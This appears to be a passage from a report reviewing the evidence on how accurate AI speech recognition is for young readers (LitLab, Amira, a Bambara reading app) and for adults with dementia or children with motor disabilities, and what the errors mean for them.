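The best evidence on a deployed product comes from a study of LitLab, which scores young children's reading from recordings. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) summarises this independent study, which Accelerate funded in nine Arkansas schools. On 200 recordings, LitLab's scores differed from the average of two human raters by 6.7%, while the raters differed from each other by 3.1%. The study also found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between the state literacy test and a reading rate based on LitLab's recordings. A high rate suggested that a child was reading well, but a low one could result from a soft voice or a noisy room. Accelerate therefore advises schools not to use LitLab's scores to find struggling readers.

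Over almost 14 weeks, 208 children whose teachers used LitLab still gained about two to three months more in reading than 202 similar children in other classrooms. Of the teachers who answered a survey, 69% said they would be very disappointed to lose the tool. However, the teachers had volunteered, and the researchers could match children only on a two-level reading score from the autumn. The effect was also more than twice the average for reading technology, and the researchers say it "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence". If the gain is real, it may come mostly from extra practice at reading aloud, which can help even when the tool gets some scores wrong.

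Amira, another American product, has more influence over decisions about individual children because schools use it to screen them for reading difficulties. *Delivering Equity* (2026), a white paper by its maker, Amira Learning, reports 96.9% agreement between Amira and human scorers on 301,858 words read by Texas pupils. Much of this agreement is expected because most children read most words correctly. The white paper also reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.70. If Amira and the human scorers flagged about the same number of words as errors, these two figures imply that each flagged about 5%. A program that marked every word as correct would then have agreed with the human scorers about 95% of the time. The human scorers would have accepted about three in ten of the words that Amira flagged.

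Overall scores are more reliable. On the company's test set, Amira's counts of words read correctly per minute had a correlation of 0.995 with human counts. Children's reading speeds vary widely, which probably explains much of the high correlation, and the correlation would be the same if the tool took 10% off every child's score.

Amira Learning blames most disagreements on poor audio, mistakes in pupil records and schools not following the instructions. Whatever the cause, the error still affects a child whose teacher relies on the score. Agreement was 0.95 in kindergarten, 0.94 in grade 1 and 0.97 in grade 2, so the company's figures don't show lower accuracy for the youngest pupils. One reason may be that the company trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of children's speech from school assessments, over 400 times the length of the transcribed part of MyST.

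New Mexico made Amira, an AI reading assessment, compulsory for kindergarten to grade 2 in 2025, including as a dyslexia screener. Robbins (2026) reports in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* that the Santa Fe and Los Alamos districts paused it in the summer of 2026, mainly because parents objected to the company storing their children's voices. Los Alamos also cited accuracy and switched to a test that teachers give in person. Albuquerque kept Amira and reported its best first- and second-grade reading scores since at least 2021, though those scores come from Amira itself. The state later let districts choose another test. News From The States reports that 35 lawmakers complained about the recordings and the lack of transparency.

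Jones reports in *The Paper* that Albuquerque had extended Amira to four-year-olds, recording them weekly, at an age when recognisers make far more errors. The company's agreement figures by grade start at kindergarten.

Public complaints about misjudged children are mostly anecdotes. In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, a mother describes her daughter stumbling over "usually". The AI tutor Amira had the girl repeat and define the word, though she knew what it meant and had only failed to sound it out. That is a poor choice of lesson rather than a recognition error. The girl's district, Las Cruces, has since turned off the recording feature and lets parents ask for a paper test.

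A child who is wrongly flagged will probably spend time on extra tests and on words they can already read. A recogniser that corrects a dyslexic child's mistakes could delay help, which is probably worse. None of these studies followed children whom a tool had misjudged, so they don't measure how often either happens.

### The Bambara reading tool

In Mali, where the World Bank estimates that 90% of children at the end of primary school can't read proficiently, an automatic test could reach children whom nobody assesses individually. To do this, Dembele and colleagues built An be kalan, an app that listens to children reading in Bambara and gives feedback on each word. They chose recognisers small enough to run on a mid-priced phone without an internet connection. The best one transcribes eight seconds of speech in under a second.

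Fine-tuning reduced that recogniser's word error rate on children under 10 from 56% to 29%. The overall rate of 22% implies a rate of about 21% for children aged 10 to 15, if the two groups read sentences of similar length. The rate for the under-10s is less certain because it is based on 93 test sentences, compared with 527 for those aged 10 to 15.

A nine-year-old who reads a ten-word sentence perfectly could see two or three words marked wrong if most of the remaining errors fall on words that children read correctly.

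The classroom trials in Bamako can't show how children react to that, because every reader was 10 or older. Nine trials supported using the app further, though evaluators found minor problems in eight of them. Teachers and children liked the feedback on individual words. The trials recorded how usable and acceptable the app was, but not how often it marked a correct word as wrong or whether anyone's reading improved.

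### Voice commands from people with dementia

The clearest evidence on voice assistants comes from *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 83 speakers from an existing corpus of 101 older Americans, who each read 30 commands to an Amazon Echo, mostly over a video call. It tested the small and medium Whisper models rather than Amazon's own recogniser, so the results don't show how often the Echo itself misrecognised the commands.

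| Group | Speakers | Average age | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 30 | 70.9 | about 12% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 28 | 72.2 | about 14% |
| Dementia | 25 | 77.8 | 32% |

The first two groups did not differ significantly, but the dementia group's error rate was significantly higher. The people with dementia were also about seven years older, but the statistical model allowed for age, which had no significant effect of its own. Quieter speech and less steady loudness, both more common in the dementia group, were associated with more errors.

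A band such as "65 and over" mixes cognitively normal people, people with mild impairment and people with dementia. If these groups contributed 70%, 20% and 10% of the words (invented shares), the pooled error rate would be 14.4%. That is close to the rate for cognitively normal people and less than half the rate for people with dementia.

The regression results imply that the small Whisper model's error rate was about 22 points higher for people with dementia than for cognitively normal people, but the medium model's was only about 6 points higher. Larger models might narrow the gap further, at least for commands that people read aloud.

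In other ways the study understates the problem. Cohn and colleagues left out four people with severe impairment, who struggled to read the commands. Two of them recorded only two or three complete commands, apparently because they had trouble saying the wake word. So people who can't start the device don't count towards its error rate. In daily life, users also have to think of the command themselves, which is harder than reading it.

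The dementia group did worst on commands that control devices, such as turning off the bedroom light, and about as well as the others on reminders. Some device commands are very short, so one wrong word in "Alexa, pause" is a 50% error rate, even if the assistant still does the right thing. The study measured only transcripts, so it can't show how often a command failed.

The effects on care are inferences. Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that people who encounter errors early are less likely to keep using a system, even if it later improves, and that assistants can interrupt slow speakers. They also cite a study in which people with dementia felt that voice assistants helped them cope with loneliness, so someone may value a device that often mishears them. None of this evidence includes a case where a misheard command led to a missed medicine or an injury.

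Some designs avoid the recogniser's weak points. One reminder system for older adults with cognitive impairment has a button that starts and stops the recording, so the user needs no wake word and can speak slowly. Cohn and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, letting relatives correct transcripts later, with the user deciding who may hear the recordings.

### Voice control for children who can't use a mouse

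Most children can use a mouse or keyboard when speech recognition fails, but some children with motor disabilities can't. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (Goller, Fraser and Graßl, 2026) describes a voice interface for Scratch, a programming language in which children drag coloured blocks together with a mouse. The paper cites research showing that up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy have dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow and can reduce recognition accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

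Their program, MeowCrophone, makes up for recognition errors by matching speech to Scratch's limited set of commands. It looks first for an exact match, then for a command that sounds similar ("place" for "plays"), then for one with similar spelling. Children can also say the number shown beside a block. The table shows the share of 192 test commands that succeeded.

| Language | Raw transcript | After matching, first choice | After matching, any choice |
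|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% |
| German | 27.1% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| Both | 46.4% | 80.2% | 84.9% |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, a child who needs ten commands to build a program would have to speak about 22 times at the raw success rate, and 12 or 13 times with matching. In practice, some commands fail repeatedly. The recognisers often transcribed "place glide" as "plays slide", which the matching couldn't correct.

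All 192 test recordings came from one speaker, who was neither a child nor disabled. Goller and colleagues did not test with children, to spare them the frustration of an early version, and they expect more errors with children's and dysarthric speech. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the errors would harm disabled children, but the test did not measure this. The mouse and keyboard still work while MeowCrophone is in use, so a teacher can step in when a command fails, but a child working alone may have no other way to continue.
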